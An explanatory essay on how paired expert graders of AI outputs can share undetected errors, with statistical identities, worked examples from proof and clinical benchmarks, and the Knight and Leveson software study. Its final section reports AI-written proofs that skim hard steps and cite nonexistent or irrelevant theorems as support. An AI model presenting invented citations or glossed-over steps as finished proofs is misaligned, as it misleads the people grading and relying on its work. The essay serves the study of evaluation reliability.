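# Errors that two expert graders share when only their disagreements are adjudicated

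## What is a concordant error, and why does the usual grading design miss it?

A concordant error is a wrong grade that two graders both give to the same item. Such errors matter wherever human experts grade the work of AI systems, because a very common way of checking the grades cannot detect them.

Researchers can sometimes measure an AI system's accuracy by checking its answers against an answer key. Mathematical proofs and medical advice usually have no key, so researchers ask experts to grade each output. These grades become the evaluation's labels, which researchers use to calculate the system's reported accuracy. Developers may later use the same labels to test automatic graders.

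A single expert makes mistakes, so many teams have two experts grade every output and bring in a third, the adjudicator, when the two grades differ. This design, called disagreement-triggered adjudication, exposes mistakes that only one grader makes. If both graders make the same mistake, their grades match, nobody reviews the item again, and the wrong grade enters the final labels, where it can't be told apart from a correct one.

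### How the procedure runs

Two experts independently grade the same output using the same marking scheme. If their grades match, the output is an agreed item and the shared grade becomes final. If they differ, the output is a disputed item, and an adjudicator reads it and decides the final grade.

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) describe these steps unusually clearly in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, although their experts were writing reference answers for an AI system to match, not grading its outputs. The team used 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each patient, two of four oncologists independently reviewed the chart and answered the questions. Their answers agreed on 326 questions (65.2%), and those answers entered the reference set without further review. A senior haematologist adjudicated the rest,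 after which 143 questions (28.6%) entered the set and the team excluded the other 31 (6.2%), leaving 469.

Evaluations of AI-written mathematics use the same arrangement. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, two independent experts graded each problem whenever possible, and a third adjudicated their disagreements. The human-review protocol in *PACE* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for research mathematics, also uses two independent assessments followed by adjudication of the differences.

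In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students label 900 single responses and 300 longer conversations from AI tutors as safe, unsafe or unsure, to check whether automated scoring of harm matched human judgment. The students resolved disagreements by discussion, and a third reviewer decided when both chose "unsure". Some items the students agreed on were therefore reviewed, but a harmful response that both labelled safe would not be.

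The graders can be AI models, and there can be more than two. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) used AI models to tag research papers by the concerns the papers raise. It provisionally accepted 217 matching sets of tags and sent only the 40 papers with conflicting tags to a further model. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three people read 651 grant descriptions and then jointly adjudicate the 152 on which they disagreed. The other 499 kept the label that all three had given.

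### The four possible outcomes

Suppose each output is either correct or incorrect, and two experts each grade it as one or the other. Each grade can be right or wrong, so there are four combinations.

| First grader | Second grader | Do the grades match? | Does the adjudicator see the item? | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | No | Right |
| Wrong | Right | No | Yes | The adjudicator's decision |
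| Right | Wrong | No | Yes | The adjudicator's decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No | Wrong |

The team comparing grades cannot tell the top row from the bottom row, because both show two matching grades. To tell them apart, the team would need to know the true grade, but the procedure gathers no further evidence about it when the graders agree.

A concordant error occurs when two graders give an item the same wrong grade. If there are only two possible grades, graders who are both wrong always agree. The graders in *QEDBENCH* chose among six scores between 0 and 1, so two of them could both misjudge a proof but give it different scores, in which case the third expert would see it.

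Suppose an AI system writes a two-page proof about whole numbers. On the first page, *p* is a prime number, and the proof correctly uses the fact that a prime which divides a product must divide one of its factors. On the second page, the proof applies the same reasoning to *n*, claiming that because *n* divides *ab* but not *a*, it must divide *b*. But *n* need not be prime here, so the step is invalid. (The number 6 divides 4 × 3, but it divides neither 4 nor 3.) Two experts, grading separately, each mistake the step for the familiar lemma and mark the proof as correct. Their grades match, so the proof enters the data as a success for the AI system. If only one of them had caught the error, the proof would have gone to a third mathematician, who would have known that something in it was in dispute.

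These two experts both graded a flawed output as correct, which is a false acceptance. Two graders can also share the opposite mistake, for instance if both reject a valid proof because it takes an unfamiliar route.

### Why evaluators use the design anyway

Expert time is scarce, and sending only the disputes to a third reader saves much of it. The human grading for *QEDBENCH* took 48 evaluators more than 1,000 hours. All had doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and the organisers matched them to problems within their own publication areas. A third reading of every proof would add roughly half as much work again. In the myeloma study, where only the disputes went to a third reader, the senior haematologist had 174 questions to look at instead of 500.

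A third reading is also most likely to find a grading mistake on a disputed item. When the only grades are "correct" and "incorrect", one of the two graders must be wrong on every disputed item, whereas an agreed item may contain no grading mistake. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two groups of human teaching assistants graded the same student work and agreed on the quality of the solution 86.67% of the time. They often disagreed because one grader had missed an error. An adjudicator who reviews such disputes will correct many wrong grades per hour. But in each of them a trained grader missed an error, and nothing in the procedure prevents two graders from missing the same one.

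The usual design leaves agreed items unchecked on the assumption that two graders seldom make the same error. Yi (2026) states this assumption in *Double Triangle Annotation*, which describes a system where pairs of AI models transcribe old French medical directories. The system accepts an entry automatically when two models produce the same text, on the grounds that independent strong models are unlikely to make the same error in the same place, and sends conflicts to a person. Over 85% of 13,595 entries passed because the models agreed. The argument depends on the models' errors being independent, so Yi's design includes spot checks of randomly chosen accepted entries to see whether the assumption still holds. There is at least as much reason to check it when two human experts share training and a marking scheme.

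### Agreement and accuracy

Papers that use two graders usually report how well the graders agreed, which readers easily mistake for a measure of how good the labels are. The agreement rate is the share of items on which both graders give the same grade, and it can be computed from the grades alone. Accuracy is the share of grades that are right. Measuring it requires a reference standard, which is the best available way to establish the true grade, such as a formal proof check or a long expert review.

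Some agreement comes about by luck, and more of it when one grade is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70. One labels 30% of the utterances as statements and the other labels 40%, so by chance they would both choose "statement" 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and both choose "request" 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

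The correction for chance agreement can be large when most outputs deserve the same grade, because graders who give nearly everything that grade will often agree even if they grade carelessly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged the answers of five AI models. Average agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 80.1% to 89.1% depending on the model, but average kappa was only 0.555 to 0.656. The two measures diverged most for the two models whose answers were seldom correct (13.6% and 16.6% of the answers with a settled grade).

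Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared mistakes, because its formula does not include the true grade. Two graders who apply the same faulty marking scheme with perfect consistency reach a kappa of 1. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong, so good agreement "cannot ensure validity". Poor agreement, however, does show that some grades are wrong or that the scheme does not suit the material.

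It is easy to infer accuracy from agreement between graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a set of 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two annotators scored them from 0 to 7, giving exactly the same score to 58% and coming within one point on 85%. A weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, was 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues conclude from these figures, and from a low average difference between the graders, that the set is "a reliable gold standard". Better evidence for this is that they planted the errors themselves, to match chosen deductions in the marking scheme, and so had information about the flaws that did not depend on the graders noticing them. Evaluations of spontaneous AI output usually have no such information. Hazra and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.76,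 for the tutoring labels, but there it shows only that the two students applied the categories consistently.

Two graders can give the same grade for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the verdicts of AI judges and clinicians on whether medical chatbots had left out important information. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully aligned in only 24.6% of cases. That figure does not carry over to pairs of clinicians, because one of the two judges was an AI, but comparing only final grades would miss such differences between any two graders.

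Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, encountered the gap between agreement and accuracy while labelling factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. Their first annotators were a mix of medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, and most answers had two to eight annotators. Pairs of annotators gave a section of text the same label about 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, was only 0.15 because in nearly all of those agreements both people had found no error. The annotators were unanimous on 77% of the 1,741 sections, but they unanimously found an error in only six.

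Cecil and Freedman suspected that people were missing errors, so in addition to the 402 disputed sections, they selected 389 that only an AI model, GPT-5, had flagged. Medical experts and fact-checkers adjudicated these and a few further cases, 834 sections in all, and found errors in most of them. The pool still included only sections that a person or the model had flagged, or that were already suspect because of how the data was constructed. Cecil and Freedman describe relying on disagreement as standard in adjudication and list it among their study's limitations.

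### Disputes with no right answer

Graders also differ when neither has made a mistake. Among the cases that went to adjudication in the myeloma study, 39.2% were interchangeable or equivalent answers, 36.4% were differences of no clinical significance, and only 8.4% were clinically significant disagreements. For *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two clinicians scored 100 AI answers about health records and differed on 14, mostly answers that were partly right when the reference answer was comprehensive. The paper attributes these differences to an ambiguous criterion, which did not specify how much of a full answer counts as correct.

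A concordant error is possible only where a grade can be right or wrong, as in judging whether a proof contains a false step. If a criterion permits both grades, two graders who agree on either one have not made an error.

### Two error rates with different denominators

For items of that kind, two quantities describe how much error remains after adjudication. The hidden error rate is the share of agreed items whose grade is wrong, so its denominator is the agreed items only. The residual label error is the share of all final labels that are wrong, and its denominator is every item, agreed or disputed. It includes the adjudicator's own mistakes:

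residual label error = (share of items agreed × hidden error rate) + (share of items disputed × adjudicator's error rate)

In an invented set of 100 outputs, both graders are right on 80, exactly one is wrong on 12, and both are wrong on 8. The agreement rate is 88%, and the hidden error rate is 8 out of 88, or 9.1%. If the adjudicator decides all 12 disputes correctly, the residual label error is 8 out of 100, or 8%. If the adjudicator gets 3 of the 12 wrong, the residual label error rises to 11%, while the hidden error rate stays at 9.1%. Better adjudication can't lower the residual label error below 8%, because the adjudicator never sees the 8 outputs that both graders got wrong.

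The two rates move further apart as disputes become more common. In the myeloma study, two oncologists agreed on 326 of the 469 final answers, so a hidden error rate of 10% would mean about 33 wrong answers, or 7% of the whole set. Moll and colleagues report that the senior haematologist reviewed 115 cases in which the AI system differed from the reference, and found that the system was right and the reference wrong in 11. The residual label error is therefore at least 2.3%. It could be higher because the review did not cover answers on which the system and the reference agreed. Calculating the hidden error rate would require knowing how many of the 326 agreed answers were wrong.

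## How many errors can hide among agreed grades?

The number of concordant errors depends on how often each grader is wrong and how often both are wrong about the same item. The arithmetic is simplest with two possible grades, because graders who are both wrong then always agree. Let *e1* and *e2* be the two graders' error rates, the share of all items each grades wrongly.

If two graders err independently, the share of items they both get wrong is the product of their error rates, *e1* × *e2*. Two graders who each err on 10% of items would then both be wrong on 1%. If their errors aren't independent, that share could be anywhere from 0%, when they err on entirely different items, to 10%, when they err on exactly the same ones. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a paper on compressed language models, proves limits on how often two models can both be right, given the accuracy of each. The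 same limits apply to errors. Two graders can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, and if their error rates add up to less than 100%, it is possible that they are never both wrong.

### Error correlation

The error correlation, *r*, describes where in this range a pair of graders falls:

P(both wrong) = e1 × e2 + r × √( e1(1 − e1) × e2(1 − e2) )

The first term is the share expected if the graders err independently, and the second is the excess. *r* is the correlation coefficient between whether the first grader is wrong about an item and whether the second is. It is 0 if their errors are independent, 1 if they err on exactly the same items, and negative if they tend to err on different ones.

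If two graders each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of items. An error correlation of 0.3 raises this to 3.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%. The proportional increase is larger when graders are more accurate. With error rates of 2%, independent graders would both be wrong on 0.04% of items, but a correlation of 0.5 would raise this to about 1%, roughly 25 times as many.

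The correlation between graders' errors is different from the correlation between their grades. The usual measure of correlation between grades is the phi coefficient, which needs only a count of how often the graders accepted and rejected the same items. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) review it in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*. Two excellent graders will have a high phi because both are usually right. Calculating the error correlation, *r*, requires knowing which grades are wrong.

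### What the disagreement rate reveals

A team that compares two sets of grades learns the disagreement rate, *d*. With two possible grades, an item is disputed exactly when one grader is wrong and the other is right. Adding *e1* and *e2* therefore counts every disputed item once and every concordant error twice:

e1 + e2 = d + 2 × P(both wrong)

Writing *p* for the average of the two error rates and dividing by two gives

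P(both wrong) = p − d/2

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, prove this identity for automatic classifiers. It holds however correlated the errors are. If the adjudicator decides every dispute correctly, only concordant errors remain, so *p* − *d*/2 is also the residual label error. In the earlier example with 12 disputes and 8 concordant errors among 100 outputs, *p* is 14%, so *p* − *d*/2 is 14% − 6% = 8%.

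Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Is Not Superseded*, apply the same identity to an AI model that decides whether an assistant should delete a stored fact about its user. They compared the model's decisions on 27 difficult cases with labels chosen mostly by a majority of three AI annotators. If we take one human annotator's reading as the truth, the model was wrong on 10 cases and the labels were wrong on 11, including 7 that the model also got wrong. The model and the labels therefore differed on only 10 + 11 − 14 = 7 cases, although the model made 10 errors. The error correlation in this small example is about 0.46.

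A team without true grades can't use the identity directly, because it knows the disagreement rate *d* but not *p*. However, *p* must be at least *d*/2, because the share of items that both graders get wrong can't be negative. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) reports a minimum of this kind, called Smyth's bound, for people marking features in images. The minimums for their average error rate ranged from 1.1% to 3.1% across four sets of images. The disagreement rate doesn't give a corresponding maximum for *p*.

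The identity also implies that, for graders with a given error rate, more agreement means more concordant errors. If *p* is 10%, both graders are wrong on 1% of items when they disagree on 18%, and on 8% of items when they disagree on 4%. Agreement may therefore rise after a training session because the graders make fewer mistakes or because they share more of them.

### A worked example: the Open Proof Corpus

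For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 judges mark 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. About 10% of the proofs, or roughly 500, each had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

Dekoninck and colleagues used this figure to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. They assumed that judges err independently and at the same rate, *p*. Two judges agree when both are right, which happens with probability (1 − p)², or when both are wrong, which happens with probability p². Therefore

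0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This simplifies to p(1 − p) = 0.048, which gives a *p* of about 5.06%. The equation has a second solution near 95%, but that would mean the judges are nearly always wrong. The paper rounds the result to 5% and calls it a low level of noise.

Under the same assumptions, both judges are wrong on p² of the proofs, or about 0.26%. The identity gives the same answer, since 5.06% − 4.8% = 0.26%. That is one or two of the roughly 500 proofs that two judges graded, few enough to ignore for most purposes.

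This reassuring result depends on independence. If the judges have equal error rates but correlated errors, the disagreement rate is

d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

With *d* fixed at 9.6%, each value of *r* gives a new value of *p*. The identity then gives the share of proofs that both judges got wrong, and dividing that share by 0.904 gives the hidden error rate.

| Error correlation, r | Each judge's error rate, p | Both judges wrong (share of all proofs graded twice) | Hidden error rate (share of agreed proofs) |
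|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 0.26% | 0.28% |
| 0.3 | 7.4% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.8% | 6.0% | 6.6% |

The correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 are illustrative, because Dekoninck and colleagues did not measure *r*. All three rows fit the observed agreement equally well. From the top row to the bottom, each judge's error rate roughly doubles, but the number of proofs both judges got wrong rises from about 1 to about 30.

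The paper gives a margin of 2.6 percentage points either side of the 90.4% agreement rate. If the judges' errors are independent, that margin corresponds to both judges being wrong on between 0.13% and 0.43% of proofs, a much narrower range than the one in the table. Having both judges grade more proofs would narrow the margin but would not settle which row is right, because it would provide no information about *r*.

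The 5% estimate is also close to 4.8%, the lowest error rate that the disagreements allow. If *r* is zero or positive, the minimum is 5.06%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves more generally that when annotators' correct answers are positively correlated, their agreement sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. The 5% is therefore better read as a minimum than as a central estimate, unless there is reason to think that judges tend to err on different proofs.

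A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a trained judge had overlooked a real error in the proof, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them. This finding is not enough to determine the size of *r*. For much of the project, the judges also saw AI-written lists of possible problems in each proof, which could have directed their attention to the same places.

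About 90% of the proofs have a grade from only one judge. The expected share of wrong labels among those is *p*, which is 5.1% in the top row of the table and 10.8% in the bottom row. The paper also uses 90.4% as the human baseline when it reports how accurately AI models judge proofs, but that figure is the rate at which two judges agree. A single judge's accuracy would be about 95% if errors were independent and 89% if *r* were 0.5.

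### Why agreement and kappa do not limit the hidden error rate

The Open Proof Corpus calculation assumed that the two judges had equal error rates. Without such assumptions, the grades are compatible with any hidden error rate. Suppose two experts grade 100 outputs. They both accept 60, both reject 30, and split on the other 10, with each expert accepting 5 of those. If every agreed grade is right, the hidden error rate is zero. If 9 of the 60 outputs that both accepted are flawed, the hidden error rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The experts' grades are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from the grades alone is too. The same argument works for any number of wrong agreed grades from 0 to 90.

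Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, reach a similar conclusion by counting equations and unknowns. Two graders have one agreement rate, which gives one equation, but three unknown error rates: one for each grader and one for both being wrong together. Three graders have four agreement rates, including the rate at which all three agree, and seven unknown error rates. In general, n graders have n more unknowns than equations, so extra assumptions are needed to solve for the error rates. For example, if three graders err independently and are right more often than not, their agreement rates determine all their error rates, but these results can be wrong if the errors are not independent.

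Kappa has the same limit. For the two experts who graded 100 outputs, observed agreement is 90% and chance agreement is 54.5%, so kappa is about 0.78. It has this value whether the hidden error rate is zero or 10%, though many readers would find it reassuring.

A low kappa can be just as hard to interpret. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked a set of annotations and agreed on 92.6% of them on average. Kappa was 0.067 because the experts marked nearly everything as correct. The paper also reports an adjusted kappa of 0.853. As Tian and colleagues explain, the adjusted version treats chance agreement as one half whatever grades the experts give, so with two grades it equals twice the agreement rate minus one and adds no information beyond that rate.

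To put an upper limit on shared errors, a team needs some information about the true grades. Suppose it tested its graders on similar outputs with known flaws and found that each errs on at most 8% of items. If the graders then disagreed on 9.6% of items, both would be wrong on at most 8% − 4.8% = 3.2%, where 4.8% is half the disagreement rate.

### When graders mostly miss flaws

False acceptances and false rejections may not be equally common. A grader whose attention lapses can miss a flaw in a long proof, but a grader who rejects a proof usually has to point to something wrong with it. If graders miss flaws more often than they invent them, their shared errors will be concentrated among the outputs that both accept.

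*Beyond Consensus* (2025) shows a strong pattern of this kind in AI graders. It tested how well 14 AI models, acting as validators, could tell valid labels from invalid ones. The models unanimously recognised about 58% of the valid labels but only 2% of the invalid ones, and all 14 missed 26% of the invalid labels. Independent errors could not produce this result, because 14 independent validators would need an average miss rate of at least 91% to all miss 26% of the invalid labels. At that rate, there would be practically no invalid labels that all 14 caught.

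A single error correlation hides this difference between the two kinds of mistake. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) therefore defines error correlation separately for each true label. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* makes the same split for two medical tests, treating patients with and without the disease separately. In terms of grading, let *f* be the share of outputs that are flawed, *m1* and *m2* the shares of flawed outputs that each grader accepts, and *s1* and *s2* the shares of correct outputs that each grader rejects. Then

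P(both wrong) = f × (m1 × m2 + c_flawed) + (1 − f) × (s1 × s2 + c_correct)

The two *c* terms are covariances, which measure how much more often the graders make mistakes together within each group of outputs than they would if their mistakes were independent. The formula has seven unknowns, but the grades provide only three independent numbers: the shares of outputs that both graders accept, that only the first accepts, and that only the second accepts.

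The Open Proof Corpus shows how much the direction of error can matter. Judges marked 43% of the whole corpus as correct. When two judges graded the same proof, they disagreed 9.6% of the time. If each judge also accepted 43% of these proofs, both accepted 38.2% and both rejected 52.2%. In the extreme case, judges would never reject a correct proof, so every mistake would be a missed flaw.

The 57% of proofs that the first judge rejected are then all flawed. The second judge accepted some of these, amounting to 4.8% of all proofs, and so missed 8.4% of the flawed proofs that the first judge caught. If the judges miss flaws independently, the second judge also missed 8.4% of the flawed proofs that the first judge accepted. The flawed proofs that both judges accepted are then 0.44% of all proofs and 1.2% of the proofs that both accepted.

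If the two judges' misses have a correlation of 0.5 among flawed proofs, each judge misses 16.8% of the flaws, and both are wrong on 6.7% of all the proofs. The hidden error rate is 7.5%, and all of these errors are in proofs that both judges accepted. Those proofs count as successes for the AI systems, but 17.7% of them are flawed.

Real judges sometimes reject valid proofs, so hidden errors would be less concentrated among accepted outputs. A team that reports one hidden error rate for all agreed items could still greatly understate the rate among accepted outputs.

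### More than two grades

On a scale with several scores, such as the one in *QEDBENCH*, two graders can both be wrong and still disagree. The identity needs one correction for such cases. Let *w* be the share of items on which both graders are wrong but give different grades. These items now count once in the disagreement rate, and they count twice in the sum of the error rates. The share of concordant errors becomes

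P(both give the same wrong grade) = p − d/2 − w/2

Suppose that out of 100 outputs, exactly one grader is wrong on 10, both are wrong in different ways on 4, and both give the same wrong grade to 3. The average error rate *p* is 12% and the disagreement rate *d* is 14%, so *p* − *d*/2 is 5%. Subtracting half of the 4% on which the graders are wrong in different ways gives the correct rate of shared errors, 3%. Without that correction, *p* − *d*/2 is an upper limit on the rate of shared errors, provided *p* is known.

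A finer scale helps only if wrong grades spread out across it. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) use the same quantity, *w*/2, in their study of image classifiers, *How many classifiers do we need?*, and point out that classifiers' answers tend to concentrate on a few labels. A model that misidentifies a photograph of a dog will probably name another animal rather than a car. Graders' scores can concentrate too. Two mathematicians who both overlook the only serious gap in a proof may well both give it full marks.

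The protection also depends on how the team defines agreement. If scores within one point of each other count as agreement, a proof that deserves 3 but receives 6 and 7 goes unchecked. If the team converts scores to pass or fail before comparing them, only two grades are possible again, and the protection is lost.

### A third grader

If a third expert grades every item and the team accepts a grade only when all three agree, an error with two possible grades goes unnoticed only if all three experts make it. The 5.06% error rate calculated for the Open Proof Corpus assumes that experts err independently. At that rate and under the same assumption, all three would be wrong on about 0.013% of proofs, or one in 7,700.

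Correlation weakens this protection, and its effect can be enormous in a large panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million items. With a correlation of 0.2 it happened about once in 2,000 items, and with a correlation of 0.5 about once in 66. (The simulation correlates hidden continuous scores that lie behind the verdicts, so these values are not directly comparable with *r*.)

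Knowing *r* for every pair of graders is not enough to work out how often all three are wrong. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on group decisions, notes that a full description of correlated voters also requires the correlations within larger groups. The bottom row of the Open Proof Corpus table can serve as an example. Suppose three judges each err on 10.8% of proofs and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5, so that any two of them are both wrong on 6.0%. All three could then be wrong on anywhere from 1.2% to 6.0% of the proofs. The third judge would expose about four-fifths of the errors that the first two share at the low end of that range, and none of them at the high end.

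## Why do experts miss the same flaws in AI outputs?

Some outputs are harder to grade than others, so two experts can make the same mistakes even if they never speak to each other. Shared training, shared materials and conversation can add to the overlap. AI outputs also tend to have flaws where experts easily overlook them.

### Unequal difficulty

Let *t* be the chance that a grader gets a particular item wrong. For a short answer with an obvious slip, *t* may be close to zero. For a long proof with one false step, it may be a half. If two graders have the same *t* for an item and work separately, they both get it wrong with probability *t* × *t*. Averaging over all items gives

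P(both wrong) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

Here E[t] is the average of *t*, which is each grader's overall error rate, so (E[t])² is the share of items that both would get wrong if their errors were independent. Var(t), the variance of *t*, measures how much difficulty differs between items. It is zero if every item is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the graders share more errors than they would if their errors were independent.

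Suppose each of two graders has a 2% chance of error on 90% of items and a 50% chance on the other 10%. Each grader's overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6.8% × 6.8% = 0.46% of items. Because the same items are hard for both, they are both wrong on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, more than five times as many. Almost all of these shared errors are on the hard items.

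Neither grader influences the other, but the error correlation, *r*, is 0.33 in this example because one grader's mistake is a sign that the item is hard. If the first grader got an item wrong, the chance that the second did too rises from 6.8% to 37%.

A team with only the grades would see the two experts disagree on 8.5% of items. If it assumed that their errors were independent, as Dekoninck and colleagues did for the Open Proof Corpus, it would estimate that each expert errs on 4.5% of items and that both err on 0.2%. Both actually err on about 13 times as many items as that estimate, and a third expert would also be wrong on about half of them.

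### Evidence from separately written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. Some proposed making critical systems more reliable through N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write a program for the same task and the system compares the outputs. Some engineers also saw a way to save effort in testing by running two versions on many cases and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed. This shortcut assumes that errors are independent, as does accepting agreed grades unchecked.

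Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when that assumption holds. They proved that programs by randomly chosen programmers fail independently only if the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail is the same for every input that has any chance of occurring. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, express this result as the equation above and think real inputs probably never meet this condition.

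*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program also had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

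Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the computer stored numbers with limited precision. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the possible arrangements of the points. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the programmers' understanding and could not trace any shared fault to the specification. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities,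 so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that some parts of the problem were harder than others, especially since the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers on a questionnaire about which parts had been hardest.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli also call the independence assumption problematic in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify it at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Writing a program is different from grading a proof, so we can't use the tenfold excess in Knight and Leveson's data to estimate the size of the problem among graders.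 The excess does show that keeping people apart is not enough to make their errors independent.

### Causes that graders share

An item's difficulty depends partly on who grades it and how. Two number theorists may both pass quickly over a point in probability that a probabilist would question. A later version of Eckhardt and Lee's model, which Popov and Littlewood describe, covers people who use different methods and may therefore struggle with different items. If *tA* and *tB* are the two graders' chances of error on an item, then

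P(both wrong) = E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

The covariance, Cov(tA, tB), is positive if the graders tend to find the same items hard. If items that are hard for one grader tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the graders share fewer errors than they would if their errors were independent.

In the earlier example, each expert has a 50% chance of error on a hard tenth of the items and a 2% chance on the rest. If the two experts' hard tenths don't overlap, both are wrong on only 0.23% of items, compared with 2.5% when they find the same items hard. Each expert still errs on 6.8% of items, but more of those errors appear as disputes, which rise from 8.5% to 13.1% of items. Choosing graders with different backgrounds can therefore lower agreement while improving the final labels. Complete separation is an extreme case, however, and Popov and Littlewood think a negative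 covariance is unlikely.

The materials that graders use can have a larger effect than their training. If a marking scheme omits a necessary condition, every grader who follows it will accept answers that violate that condition. Graders can also share an error because the reference answer is wrong. Moll and colleagues found at least 11 wrong answers in their reference set for myeloma patients. Two graders who trusted one of these answers would both reject a correct AI output and accept one that made the same mistake as the reference.

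A few faulty reference answers are enough to produce a high correlation between two graders' errors. Suppose the graders would otherwise err independently on 3% of items, but 2% of the reference answers are wrong and both graders always follow them. Each grader's error rate rises to 4.9%, and both are wrong on 2.1% of items. The error correlation is 0.39, and nearly all the shared errors come from the faulty reference answers.

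Time limits can also lead two graders to skip the same checks, since both may decide to trust a citation or skim a long calculation. If an AI-written summary lists three possible problems and leaves out a fourth, both graders may spend their time on the three. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus often had a list like this. Such a list could also reduce shared errors by pointing both graders to a real flaw, so its overall effect depends on which flaws it includes.

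Conversation between graders can create shared errors even on items of equal difficulty. If one grader spots a flaw and the other talks them out of it before they submit their grades, both submit the same wrong grade and the adjudicator never sees the item. Conversation can also alert a grader to a flaw, but the final grades don't show which happened. Graders can avoid this problem by recording their own grades before they talk, which keeps the original disagreement on record.

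### What makes flaws in AI outputs easy to miss

Mathematicians who refereed AI proofs for the First Proof project often saw long proofs with many steps that were easy to check and one that was very hard. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions were unpublished. Thirty specialists refereed the resulting 39 solutions in June 2026, with two or three referees for each. The editors passed 17, including those that needed only minor revisions.

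The referees repeatedly commented in their reports that solutions worked through routine steps in great detail but glossed over the most difficult ones. Some solutions cited "standard arguments" as the basis for a key claim. Others cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them.

One solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, was clearly written and covered the easy material at length. The crucial step, however, consisted of one vague paragraph and references to several important works that were irrelevant to the claim. A solution to a metric geometry problem cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contained no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement to be proved.

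The error in a third example, about an equation with random noise, is harder to spot. The solution had to prove that the equation has at most one long-run equilibrium distribution. It cited a known result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it can fail on a set of points with zero probability. Closing that gap was the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

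Two experts might both miss a flaw like these for several reasons. Pages of correct detail give a reader grounds to trust the author. Specialists with the same training may fill in a skipped step from memory in the same way. Finding a false citation requires opening the cited paper, which both may skip if the claim sounds right. Referees of another matroid solution thought its unproved claim was probably true but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. A less careful pair could easily have let the claim pass.

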